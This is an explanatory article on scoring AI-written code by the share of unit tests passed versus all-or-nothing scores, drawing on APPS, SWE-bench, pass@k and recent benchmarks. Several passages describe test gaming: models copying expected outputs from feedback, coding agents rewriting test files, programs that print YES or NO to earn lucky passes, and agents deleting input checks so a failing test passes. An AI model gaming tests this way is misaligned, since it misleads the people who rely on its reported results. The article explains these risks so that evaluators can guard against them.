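# Scoring AI-generated code by the share of unit tests it passes

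## What is the share of tests passed, and how is it computed?

The share of tests passed is the number of automatic tests that a program passes, divided by the number of tests for its task. Researchers mostly use it to grade code that AI models write. A stricter and more common score gives credit only to a program that passes every test. Researchers can compute both scores from a single run of the tests, but the two can be quite different for the same model.

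A unit test is an automatic check that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The Python documentation calls one such check a "test case" and a collection of them a "test suite". In work on AI-written code, the suite usually means all the tests for one task. In a typical example from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the task is to write a function that returns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The tests, which bench's *Code Evaluation* (a manual page for a scoring tool) prints in full, call the function on four pairs of numbers: 3 and 7 should give 1, 10 and 15 should give 5, 49 and 14 should give 7, and 144 and 60 should give 12.

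Software called a test runner runs the code on set inputs and checks whether it produces the expected outputs, without anyone reading the code. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, built a test runner for their benchmark of 10,000 Python problems from programming websites. It checks the returned value when the model fills in a function, and the printed text when the model writes a complete program.

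Many benchmarks also use hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trains models on the results of running their own code, uses two sets of tests. The model gets feedback from the public tests and may revise its program, and then the private tests decide whether the final program is correct. The second set is private because the feedback includes expected outputs, which a model could copy into its next answer. Coding agents (models that read files, edit them and run commands on their own) can also edit the tests themselves. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and adds the hidden tests separately, so rewriting a test file does not raise the agent's score.

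### Two scores for one program

Take one program and a suite of C tests, and write down 1 for each test that passes and 0 for each that fails. The share of tests passed is the mean of that list. The strict score is the product of the same list, so a single 0 anywhere makes it 0:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{strict score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all } C \text{ tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

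A program that passes 7 of 10 tests has a share of 0.7, and one that passes none has a share of 0, but both have a strict score of 0. The share is never lower than the strict score, because a program with a strict score of 1 also has a share of 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues averaged each score over all their problems. They called the average share the "test case average" and the average strict score "strict accuracy".

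### Averaging over many tasks

Many programs' test results can be combined into one number in two ways, which can give very different results. Suppose a model passes 9 of 10 tests on one task and 10 of 90 on another. Averaging the two tasks' pass rates gives (90% + 11%) / 2, or about 51%. Pooling all the tests gives 19 passes out of 100, or 19%.

Both calculations are correct, but they weight the tasks differently. The per-task average counts the two tasks equally, while pooling gives the second task nine times the weight of the first because it has nine times as many tests. Pooling would be reasonable if every test represented the same amount of work, but this isn't guaranteed.

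APPS computes the share of tests passed for each task, then averages those shares. Lewis (2026) does the same in *Same Model, Different Harness*, a study of how the software around a model changes its results. WideSWE has tasks that require one change across several repositories (separate code projects), and its main score credits a task only if every repository passes all its tests. An appendix adds pooled figures, which divide all the tests passed by all the tests in the group. Wang and colleagues note that this weights each repository by its number of tests.

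One of their cases is a task on Swagger, a tool for documenting web interfaces. The agent fixed the user interface, which passed 2 of 2 tests, but left the underlying library broken, and it passed 0 of 5. The average of the two repositories' pass rates is 50%, but the pooled share is 2 of 7, or 29%.

The same thing happens to whole models. On requests for new features, Claude Opus 5 passed every fail-to-pass test (a test that fails before the reference fix and passes after it) in 48.87% of repositories, but it passed only 39.82% of those tests when Wang and colleagues pooled them across repositories. An equal-weight average of the repositories' scores would have been at least 48.87%, because the fully passing repositories alone contribute that much. The failures must therefore have fallen disproportionately on repositories with large suites. Qwen 3.8 Max, running in the same agent software,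 passed every test in almost the same share of repositories, 48.12%, yet its pooled figure was 75.03%, about 35 points higher than Opus's. It's hard to say which number is the better guide to the models, but the pooled figure alone would give a misleading idea of how often Opus passed every test in a repository.

### What counts as one test

Both calculations need a value for C, which depends on what one counts. The smallest unit one could count is the assertion, a single line that compares one result with one expected value. A test function can contain several assertions, and a test file can contain several functions.

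In HumanEval, the four checks for the greatest-common-divisor problem are assertions inside one function, and Python stops running a function at the first assertion that fails. The runner, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, runs the four checks together and records one result: "passed", "timed out" or "failed". In effect C is 1, so the share equals the strict score.

Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair with the second number and the remainder of dividing the first by the second, until the remainder is 0. A faulty program might stop as soon as the remainder drops below 2. Four assertions test this program, each on a different pair of numbers. On 3 and 7, it stops one step early and returns 3 instead of 1. On the other three pairs, the remainder is never 1, so the program returns the right answers. Counted by assertion, it passes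 3 of 4. But the failing assertion comes first, so the HumanEval runner stops there and doesn't run the other three.

Computing a share on HumanEval requires splitting each problem's test function into separate tests. Gehring and colleagues did this for HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark, by converting each assertion into its own check so that feedback to the model could show which assertions failed and what values its code produced. They used the separate checks only for this feedback and computed their reported pass rates with the original function. A share computed from split tests would be fairly coarse on the original HumanEval, which has 7.7 tests per problem on average, according to *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023), so one failed test typically lowers the share by about 13 percentage points.

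*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark on removing obsolete code, computes the share over test files rather than individual tests. It counts a file as passed only if at least one test in it passes and none fails or hits an error. This applies the strict score within each file, so if a task has only one test file, the share over files equals the strict score.

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built two benchmarks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents: CropChat from public projects and CropEnterprise from a company's internal code. In the same table, they report the share of test files passed for CropChat and the share of single test cases passed for CropEnterprise. One CropChat task has 7 test scenarios in 3 files. An agent that fails one scenario would score 6 of 7 (86%) by scenario, but 2 of 3 (67%) by file under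 the all-or-nothing rule of *RepoClean*.

The results are broadly consistent with the difference in units. With the model GPT-5.6-terra in the Codex agent software, 27.1% of attempts on CropChat passed the whole suite, and the average share of files passed was 30.0%, about 3 points higher. On CropEnterprise, 21.4% of attempts passed the whole suite, and the average share of test cases passed was 47.7%, about 26 points higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units, because the projects, tasks and suites also differ (the median suite has 11 scenarios on CropChat and 5 on CropEnterprise). Still, the higher average share on CropEnterprise doesn't mean that the agent gets further on the company's code.

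### Running every test, and scoring the ones that break

A strict check can stop at the first failure because later tests can't change the result, but computing the share requires running every test. This can take much longer, especially when programs hang. Gehring and colleagues allow ten seconds per test when a problem sets no limit. With that limit, a strict check spends ten seconds on a program that never finishes. Computing the share for the same program takes three and a half minutes on a suite of 21 tests, about the average in the APPS test set, if the tests run one after another.

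If the runner stopped at the first failure, nobody can recover the share from old strict results, because the log gives only the number of tests that passed before that failure. That number depends on the order of the tests, and it is zero for the faulty divisor program above.

A test can fail because the program gives a wrong answer, raises an exception (crashes), times out or runs out of memory. Gehring and colleagues distinguish these four cases in the feedback they give their models. When the score is the share of tests passed, each of these failures normally counts against one test and doesn't affect the others. A program that is correct but slow can therefore get credit for tests with small inputs even if it times out on large ones.

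An error that prevents the program from starting reduces the share to 0, however good the rest of the code is. For example, if a bracket is missing, Python cannot load the file and no test can pass. *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026) includes this penalty in its final score for Android apps, which is the percentage of apps that compile multiplied by the percentage of test cases passed. If 8 of 10 apps compile and those 8 pass half their tests on average, the final score is 40%. A web system can still earn partial credit when some of its modules do not compile, because the site may still run.

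The score also depends on which tests are counted in the denominator, C. Suppose a suite has ten tests in two files of five, and the program's changes stop one file from loading. If the runner reports only the tests it started, and those pass, the program scores 5 of 5. If the scorer keeps C at ten, the program scores 5 of 10. Lewis notes that on FeatureBench, one of the coding benchmarks in the study, two attempts at the same task can produce different counts of target tests, and uses whatever fraction the benchmark's own evaluator reports. If a finished run has no denominator, Lewis enters a zero. For the strict score, Wang and colleagues treat any missing or invalid result as a failure.

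Runs can also break for reasons outside the program. Lu and colleagues count an attempt as unsolved if the agent exceeds its 45 minutes or if the software around it cannot export its changes. They drop an attempt only when the fault is in infrastructure the agent does not control, which happened in 5 of 8,712 attempts on CropChat. That is too few to move the averages, but if a benchmark's infrastructure were less reliable, a different rule could change its scores noticeably.

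### Counting attempts: pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the same model for the same task passes every test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* estimates it by sampling n programs per task (200 in that paper), counting the c programs that pass every test, and averaging $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$ over the tasks.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 15 of 200 programs pass. The formula gives a pass@1 of 0.075 and a pass@10 of about 0.55 (the guide prints 0.539, an arithmetic error). Pass@k rises with k because the model gets more tries. It counts whole attempts and gives no partial credit, whereas the share of tests passed counts tests within one attempt.

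The average share of tests passed and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each write ten programs for the same problem. If every program from the first model passes 9 of 10 tests, its average share is 90% and its pass@10 is 0. If one program from the second model passes every test and the other nine pass none, its average share is 10% and its pass@10 is 1. Hendrycks and colleagues combined the two ideas by reporting the test-case average for the best of five attempts as well as for a single attempt.

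### Why researchers want a graded score

The strict score works well when models solve a fair proportion of the tasks. When they solve almost none, a model whose programs do nothing and a model whose programs handle most inputs both score close to zero. This was the situation in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues justified reporting the share by saying that strict accuracy "may currently obscure model improvements". They expected later work might need only the strict score once models became good enough.

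Models have since become much better, but the problem returns each time researchers build a harder benchmark. Lewis compared two configurations of the same agent software on 183 FeatureBench tasks, using the same model and a context window (the amount of text the model can read at once) small enough to cause trouble. One configuration kept the full history of the work in view until the window filled up. The other shortened old tool outputs and intervened when the model got stuck. With the second configuration, the number of complete solutions rose from 2 to 3, which is too small a change to show a difference. The average share of fail-to-pass tests passed rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, and the direction of the change was consistent enough across tasks that chance is a poor explanation (p < 0.0001 on a paired sign test). The share therefore revealed a difference that the strict score could not,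 because there were so few complete solutions. The averages don't show whether the programs that passed more tests were close to working.

Another graded measure, which requires no tests, is the probability a language model assigns to a correct solution. The model writes code one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and assigns a probability to each, so an evaluator could calculate the probability of the whole solution and track its rise. But this requires access to the probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not have. The result also depends on which correct solution the evaluator picks, since a task usually has many.

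The probability a model assigns to its code is a weak guide to whether the code is correct. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* reports that when the HumanEval researchers sampled many programs per problem and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, that program passed all the tests on only 44.5% of the problems. On the other 55.5%, it failed at least one test, and its probability did not show whether it had failed one or all of them.

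## What did APPS find when it reported both scores?

APPS (Automated Programming Progress Standard) introduced the test-case average and strict accuracy together. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 10,000 problems, 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis.

APPS has three levels of problems. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can solve an introductory problem, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems require a more complex algorithm, such as one that works on trees or graphs. Competition problems are as hard as those in the most advanced school and university contests.

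Half of the APPS problems are for training models and half are for testing them. The test half has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the split to give this half as many tests as possible, so it averages 21.2 tests per problem, while the training half averages only about 5. *GenX* (2024), which trains models to write both code and tests, notes that many problems in the full dataset have only one test.

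### The two formulas

Suppose a benchmark has P problems, and problem number p has $C_p$ tests. Let $r_{p,c}$ be 1 if the model's program for problem p passes test number c, and 0 if it fails. The scores for the whole benchmark are then

$$\text{test-case average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{r_{p,1} + r_{p,2} + \dots + r_{p,C_p}}{C_p}$$

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \left( r_{p,1} \times r_{p,2} \times \dots \times r_{p,C_p} \right)$$

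The two scores are the mean and the product from the single-program case, averaged over all the problems. Because of the division by $C_p$, each test on a two-test problem counts for half of that problem's score, about ten times as much as a test on a 21-test problem. This matters on APPS because many of its problems have very few tests.

### What the models scored

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four language models. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-Neo (trained them further) on the APPS training problems. GPT-3 was much bigger, but it got only two worked examples in its prompt. The sizes below are in billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the scores are percentages.

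| Model | Introductory: tests passed | Introductory: strict | Interview: tests passed | Interview: strict | Competition: tests passed | Competition: strict | All: tests passed | All: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64 | 1.00 | 6.93 | 0.33 | 4.37 | 0.00 | 6.16 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40 | 1.30 | 9.11 | 0.70 | 5.05 | 0.00 | 7.96 | 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68 | 3.90 | 9.85 | 0.57 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 10.15 | 1.12 |
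| GPT-3 175B | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

On introductory problems, GPT-Neo's programs passed 14.68% of tests on average, and 3.90% of the programs passed every test (strict accuracy). Those fully correct programs contribute 3.90 points of the 14.68. The other 10.78 points come from the 96.1% of programs that failed at least one test. These failing programs passed about 11% of their tests on average, so most were far from passing them all.

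The competition results are the strongest argument for using the test-case average. No model solved any competition problem, so strict accuracy can't distinguish between them. On test-case average, GPT-Neo scored 6.54%, the larger GPT-2 5.05%, and the smaller GPT-2 4.37%. The 0.68-point gap between the two GPT-2 models over 1,000 problems could be chance on its own, but the three fine-tuned models rank in the same order at every level of difficulty, which makes a real difference more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the score for telling models apart in this way, because they had observed that programs often pass some tests but miss corner cases (unusual inputs that need special handling).

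Extra attempts didn't raise the strict score on competition problems either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model five attempts and kept the best, all three still had 0.00% strict accuracy, but their test-case averages rose to between 7.03% and 9.90%.

Syntax errors explain only part of GPT-3's low score. About 59% of its introductory programs had syntax errors and so scored 0, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. But even the 41% that loaded passed only about 1.4% of the introductory tests.

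Both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of tests on interview problems than on introductory ones, even though they solved a smaller share of the interview problems. The test-case average alone would make the harder interview problems look easier. Problems with guessable answers are one possible cause.

### Problems whose answer is YES or NO

Many contest problems ask whether something is possible, and the program has to print YES or NO. Hendrycks and colleagues found that models easily learned to print one of these two words. A program that does so has a decent chance of passing each test without solving the problem.

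A program that guesses at random, with a 1/2 chance of passing each test, passes a suite of two tests with probability 1/4, a suite of three with probability 1/8, and a suite of 21 with probability of about 1 in 2 million. Guessing therefore has little effect on strict accuracy when the suite is long. But the expected share of tests passed is one half, however many tests there are. If a tenth of a benchmark's problems were like this, a model that guessed on them and passed no tests on the rest would have a test-case average of 5%, about half of GPT-Neo's overall score.

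The one interview problem that GPT-3 solved also has only two possible answers. Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a number. Mahmoud may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and whoever can't move loses. A correct program prints "Mahmoud" if the starting number is even and "Ehab" if it is odd. Working this out takes some reasoning, but Hendrycks and colleagues say GPT-3 may have memorised the solution or guessed correctly by luck.

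*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests, filters its test problems to guard against programs that always print the same answer. It keeps only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that have at least two different outputs among them, so a program that always prints YES can't pass every test. This protects the strict score but does little for the share of tests passed. If four of the five answers are YES, the same program still gets 80%.

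### Checking for false passes

Some of the APPS test problems have only two tests. Hendrycks and colleagues included them because they were short of competition problems, though they knew that a wrong program might pass both tests by luck (a false pass). To measure how often this happened, they checked by hand the GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 passes on two-test problems were false, as was 1 of the 6 on three-test problems.

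They nevertheless reported a false positive rate below 1%:

$$\frac{8}{890-4} \approx 0.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{765-5} \approx 0.1\%$$

The denominators here are nearly all the problems of each kind, not the passes. There are 890 two-test problems, and GPT-Neo really solved 4 of them, so it wrote 886 wrong programs, of which 8 got through. (This treats every failing program as wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that tests from contest websites with many users don't reject correct programs.)

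This is the usual definition of a false positive rate, the chance that a wrong program will pass. But someone reading a table of strict accuracy wants to know the chance that a passing program is wrong, which is the number of false passes divided by all passes. That is 8 of 12 (67%) with two tests, 1 of 6 (17%) with three, and half across both groups.

The two rates are so far apart because GPT-Neo hardly ever wrote a correct program. With 886 wrong programs and 4 right ones, tests that pass one wrong program in a hundred will still produce more false passes than true ones. The 67% figure is a loose estimate because it comes from only 12 programs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 86%. Even so, I don't think the claim that the noise is negligible is correct.

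 Even at the bottom of that interval, about two in five of these passes would be false.

The effect on the results table is easier to bound. GPT-Neo's strict accuracy of 1.12% corresponds to 56 of 5,000 problems counted as solved. If the hand-checked programs came from the same run, at least 9 of those 56 solutions were wrong, and the true figure is at most 0.94%. Removing those 9 passes would lower the test-case average of 10.15% by at most 0.18 percentage points. That average may also include much credit for lucky guesses in programs that failed, which the hand check didn't cover.

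About a third of the problems in the test half of APPS have only two or three tests (890 have two and 765 have three), so the average of 21.2 doesn't describe a typical problem well. The AlphaCode paper checked one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems that one of its models had solved, and found that 60% of those programs were wrong. The model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many more chances to pass.

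### Did later papers drop the softer score?

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the test-case average might become unnecessary as models improved. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model just two months after APPS was published, already reported only strict results on APPS. It says that the test-case average served only to reduce the variance of the measurements when strict results were very low, and that "We avoid this metric".

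Codex's strict results were also very low. With one attempt per problem, it solved 0.02% of the competition problems. The paper responds to this by allowing more attempts, and with 1,000 per problem the figure rises to 3.23%. It also keeps a narrow form of partial credit by reporting a second figure that includes programs which gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on some tests. Including them raises the 3.23% to 5.85%.

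Several later papers on APPS also used only the strict score. *Less is More* (2022), a study of shortened problem statements, uses strict accuracy, which it describes as comparable to pass@1 when the model writes one program per problem. In *CODET*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported pass@k. Their strongest model solved 27.2% of introductory, 5.1% of interview and 1.8% of competition problems at the first attempt. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) reports pass@1 on a random sample of 300 problems.

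But other researchers kept both scores after models had become far more capable. *RethinkMCTS* (2024), which searches over a model's reasoning steps, reports them as "pass rate" and "pass@1". Without the search, GPT-4o-mini passed 35% of the tests on competition problems and solved 16% of the problems outright. Strict accuracy was no longer zero, so the original reason for scoring the share of tests passed no longer applied.

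*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still reports both scores on APPS, using 100 problems from each level, and its results show that the choice of score can affect how methods compare. The paper tests several ways of getting better programs from the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Sampling 16 programs and selecting one gave an average pass rate of 60.18%, and PG-TD, which runs candidate programs on sample tests while the model is writing, gave 60.48%. However, PG-TD solved 42.00% of the problems, while sampling solved 36.33%. A third method, LATS, had a higher pass rate than PG-TD (64.57%) but solved fewer problems (38.67%).

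Li and colleagues' method came first on both scores, so the choice of score doesn't affect their main conclusion. *AuPair* (2025), a paper on repairing faulty programs, also finds consistent trends across the two scores. It uses the share of tests passed as its main score and reports strict accuracy in an appendix. The two scores seem to rank methods the same way when the differences between them are large, and to rank them differently mostly when methods are close.

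The pair has also spread to other benchmarks, often under new names. *AixBench* (2022) calls the share "AvgPassRatio" and prefers it to pass@k, arguing that a program passing 90% of its tests is already useful to a developer. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *SpecCoder* (2026) both report AvgPassRatio next to pass@1. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark on writing code that fits into an existing project, credits APPS for its two scores but uses them for a different reason. Each of its tests exercises a separate use of the code, so a partial score indicates how much of the required functionality works, regardless of how strong the model is.

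### What contest benchmarks report now

Benchmarks built from programming contests, which are the most similar to APPS, mostly adopted all-or-nothing scoring, as Hendrycks and colleagues expected. AIMS's *LiveCodeBench*, a Stanford record of results on a benchmark of 1,055 contest problems, scores results as either 0 or 1. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that, within eight attempts, Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73.02% of the problems from five university contests in late 2025. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports average accuracy over eight attempts on Codeforces problems, using tests that catch 92.45% of wrong submissions.

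The strict score suits many of these contests because they count a submission only if it passes every hidden test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, instead divides each problem into subtasks with their own points. According to *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the 2026 olympiad had six problems worth 100 points each, and a contestant's score on a problem was the sum of their best scores on its subtasks, even if those came from different submissions.

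AI developers who enter the olympiad report their results in olympiad points. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on the 2025 problems, along with strict scores on other contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports 535.4 out of 600 for a system that competed live in 2026, when the best human contestant scored 498.27.

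## How do SWE-bench's two kinds of test change the calculation?

A contest program is written from scratch, so every test it passes is a result of the model's work. SWE-bench gives the model an existing software project to change. Most of the project's tests already pass, so counting them all would give a high score to a model that does nothing. SWE-bench therefore separates the tests that should start passing after the change from the tests that already pass and should keep passing.

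### How a repository becomes a set of tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In the benchmark, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and has to write its own change (a "patch").

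Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited the project's test files. They split each one into its test changes and the remaining changes, which serve as the reference fix. Then they ran the tests twice:

1. They restored the project to its state before the pull request, installed it and added the new tests.
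2. They ran every test in the files that the pull request had edited.
3. They applied the reference fix and ran the same tests again.

A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference fix is applied and passes afterward. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, and it checks that a change hasn't broken anything. SWE-bench leaves tests that still fail after the reference fix out of the score.

Jimenez and colleagues dropped any task without a fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks where the first run's errors suggested that the tests called a function or class that the reference fix had introduced, since a model can't be expected to guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

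One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Its Huber regression model crashed when a user gave it true/false values instead of numbers. The task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks for this crash, and nine pass-to-pass tests from the same file, which check other behavior, such as whether the regression handles weighted data correctly. An AI model that leaves the code unchanged passes nine of the ten tests.

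The pass-to-pass tests come only from files that the pull request edited, so a change can break another part of the project without failing any of them.

### How many tests of each kind, and what counts as resolved

The average task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass and about 111.7 are pass-to-pass. But a few very large suites raise these averages (one task has 1,633 fail-to-pass tests). The median task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

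Only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. On the other 60%, the share of fail-to-pass tests passed can only be 0 or 1, so it can't show partial progress.

A task counts as resolved if the model's patch applies to the code and every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test then passes. A test with no result counts as failed. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% when given files selected by a search tool.

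This strict score is 0 if any test of either kind fails, so the division into two kinds doesn't affect it. With partial credit, however, someone has to decide how much to deduct for a broken test.

### What the official grading code computes

The grading code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* prints in full, computes one pass rate for the fail-to-pass tests and another for the pass-to-pass tests. It then assigns one of three labels:

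- "Full" if both rates are 1.
- "Partial" if some but not all fail-to-pass tests pass, and every pass-to-pass test passes.
- "No" in all other cases.

A change that fixes every fail-to-pass test but breaks one pass-to-pass test gets a "no", the same as a change that fixes nothing. Only "full" counts as resolved, and the report for each task doesn't record the "partial" label. The report can list the tests that passed and failed, and a researcher who has these lists can compute any of the partial scores below. *TDAD* (2026) points out that the public leaderboard rankings don't show the pass-to-pass results, so readers of the leaderboards can't compute these scores.

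The code also treats skipped tests differently for the two kinds. (A test runner may skip a test when, say, a library it needs is missing.) A skipped pass-to-pass test counts as maintained, but a skipped fail-to-pass test counts as failed. According to a comment in the code, the second rule is necessary because a change that caused every fail-to-pass test to be skipped would otherwise count as fully resolved. The code would have no passes or failures to count, and in that case it returns a rate of 1.

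The code lists six JavaScript projects under a "fail only" mode, in which a test fails only if the log reports a failure, so a test missing from the log counts as a pass. With this rule alone, a change that stopped the suite from starting would pass every test, so the code first looks for evidence that the suite ran.

### Why the two kinds must not be pooled

Suppose a task has 10 fail-to-pass tests and 90 pass-to-pass tests. An empty change passes the 90 pass-to-pass tests, so it scores 90%. A change that fixes 7 of the 10 and breaks 1 of the 90 passes 7 + 89 = 96 tests, so it scores 96%. This is only 6 points higher than the empty change, even though a score of 96% makes the work look nearly finished.

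The table shows how several changes to this task would score. The "net" score is the number of fixed tests minus the number of broken tests, divided by 10.

| Change | All tests pooled | Fail-to-pass tests only | Zero if anything breaks | Net of broken tests | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fixes 7, breaks 0 | 97% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |
| Fixes 7, breaks 1 | 96% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 | No |
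| Fixes 10, breaks 1 | 99% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | No |
| Fixes 10, breaks 10 | 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Fixes 10, breaks 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

When the two kinds of test are pooled, only the top ten points of the score reflect useful work. That range also varies between tasks, which makes an average of pooled scores hard to interpret. With SWE-bench's median counts of 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an empty change scores 98%. With the average counts for tasks from the plotting library matplotlib, 2.4 fail-to-pass and 242.4 pass-to-pass, it scores about 99%.

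Wang and colleagues report the two pass rates separately. GPT in the Codex agent software passed 81.74% of the fail-to-pass tests and 98.84% of the pass-to-pass tests, while Gemini passed 8.67% and 97.18%. One set of 89 tasks in their paper has 2,532 fail-to-pass tests and 18,051 pass-to-pass tests. If the main results have about the same mix, the pooled scores would be roughly 97% for GPT and 86% for Gemini. Pooling would shrink the gap between them from 73 points on the fail-to-pass tests to about 10, and an empty change would score 88%, slightly more than Gemini.

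The pass-to-pass rate is no better as a score on its own, since an empty change gets 100%. Gemini had the second-highest pass-to-pass rate of the seven configurations and by far the lowest fail-to-pass rate.

### Counting only the fail-to-pass tests

The simplest alternative is to leave the pass-to-pass tests out of the partial score. This gives the fail-to-pass fraction, which Lewis used to compare agent configurations:

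$$\text{fail-to-pass fraction} = \frac{\text{fail-to-pass tests that pass after the change}}{\text{all fail-to-pass tests}}$$

An empty change scores 0, and 7 fixes out of 10 score 0.70.

The case for this score is that it rises only when the model fixes more of what the issue asked for. The number of pass-to-pass tests in the same files doesn't affect it.

This score ignores damage to existing code. A model could make a failing test pass by deleting an input check that the rest of the project relies on, and still score 1.00. Reporting a strict score alongside it reduces this problem. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) takes this approach on 61 tasks whose requirements change as the agent works. Its partial score counts only the requirements that the final code meets, while its strict score also requires the project's original tests to still pass. If the partial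 score rises while the strict score stays flat, readers still can't tell whether the agent is leaving work unfinished or breaking existing code, so I think it's better to report the pass-to-pass rate as well.

How often does the damage matter? Jimenez and colleagues sorted the patches from their original experiments into six outcomes. These are the counts for Claude 2, when it was given the files that the reference fix had edited:

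| Outcome | Fail-to-pass tests passing | Pass-to-pass tests passing | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All | All | 110 |
| Breaking resolved | All | Not all | 26 |
| Partially resolved | Some | All | 15 |
| Work in progress | Some | Not all | 20 |
| No-op | None | All | 471 |
| Regression | None | Not all | 436 |

Of the 968 patches that applied but didn't resolve the task, 907 fixed no fail-to-pass test, so they would get no credit under any of these rules except pooling. The choice of rule matters for the other 61. Of those, 46 also broke something, and 26 of the 46 had fixed everything the issue asked for. The fail-to-pass fraction gives those 26 patches full marks. A rule that cancels credit for any breakage scores all 46 at zero and leaves only 15 patches with partial credit.

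Breakage is still common with much newer models. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests agents on a framework for numerical computing, finds that between 44.1% (Codex 5.3) and 65.4% (Gemini 3.1) of failed attempts broke a test that had passed before. Many failed attempts would look nearly finished if judged by the agent's own tests, since 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests it had written.

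### Cancelling credit when anything breaks

A stricter rule gives the fail-to-pass fraction if every pass-to-pass test still passes, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench's "partial" label follows the same logic.

The argument for it is that a maintainer wouldn't merge a change that breaks working features, however much else it fixes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) builds this into its grading with "gates", conditions that set the whole score to zero if a change violates them. One gate requires all the repository's own tests to pass, and another requires the agent to leave those tests untouched.

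*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also has a milder penalty, called a "blocker". A task writer can mark a property as essential, and a change that lacks it can't score above a cap, such as 0.60. If a benchmark applied that cap to changes that break a test, the change that fixes 7 and breaks 1 would score 0.60 instead of 0.

Cancellation ignores how much a change broke. A change that breaks 1 test out of 90 gets the same zero as one that breaks all 90. Cancellation also makes partial credit harder to earn on tasks with more pass-to-pass tests. If each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking, independently of the others, a change would break none of 51 tests 95% of the time, but none of 793 tests only 45% of the time. (Real breakages tend to come in clusters, so the effect is probably smaller.) A single faulty pass-to-pass test would also cancel the credit for everything else.

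People can also disagree about what counts as damage. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of requests on the same project, with a new conversation for each request. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to make a set of decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) work when stacked on top of each other. Because the decorators were a recent addition, it treated them as having no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed. Cancellation would give this change a zero even if the decorators now stacked perfectly.

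I don't think this excuses the agent, which had added those decorators itself in the latest change to the project. For every model in *BOBA*, the most common first failure in a chain is broken existing behaviour, at 37% to 55% of first failures. When an existing test broke, it was usually a hidden test from an earlier request in the same chain (1,111 of 1,251 cases). An agent that keeps undoing its own work is making less progress than a fail-to-pass fraction would suggest, which is a good reason to penalise breakage.

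### Charging in proportion to the damage

*CoreCodeBench* (2025) measures improvement over the unchanged code:

$$\text{PassRate} = \frac{N_{\text{pass}} - N_{\text{retest}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{retest}}}$$

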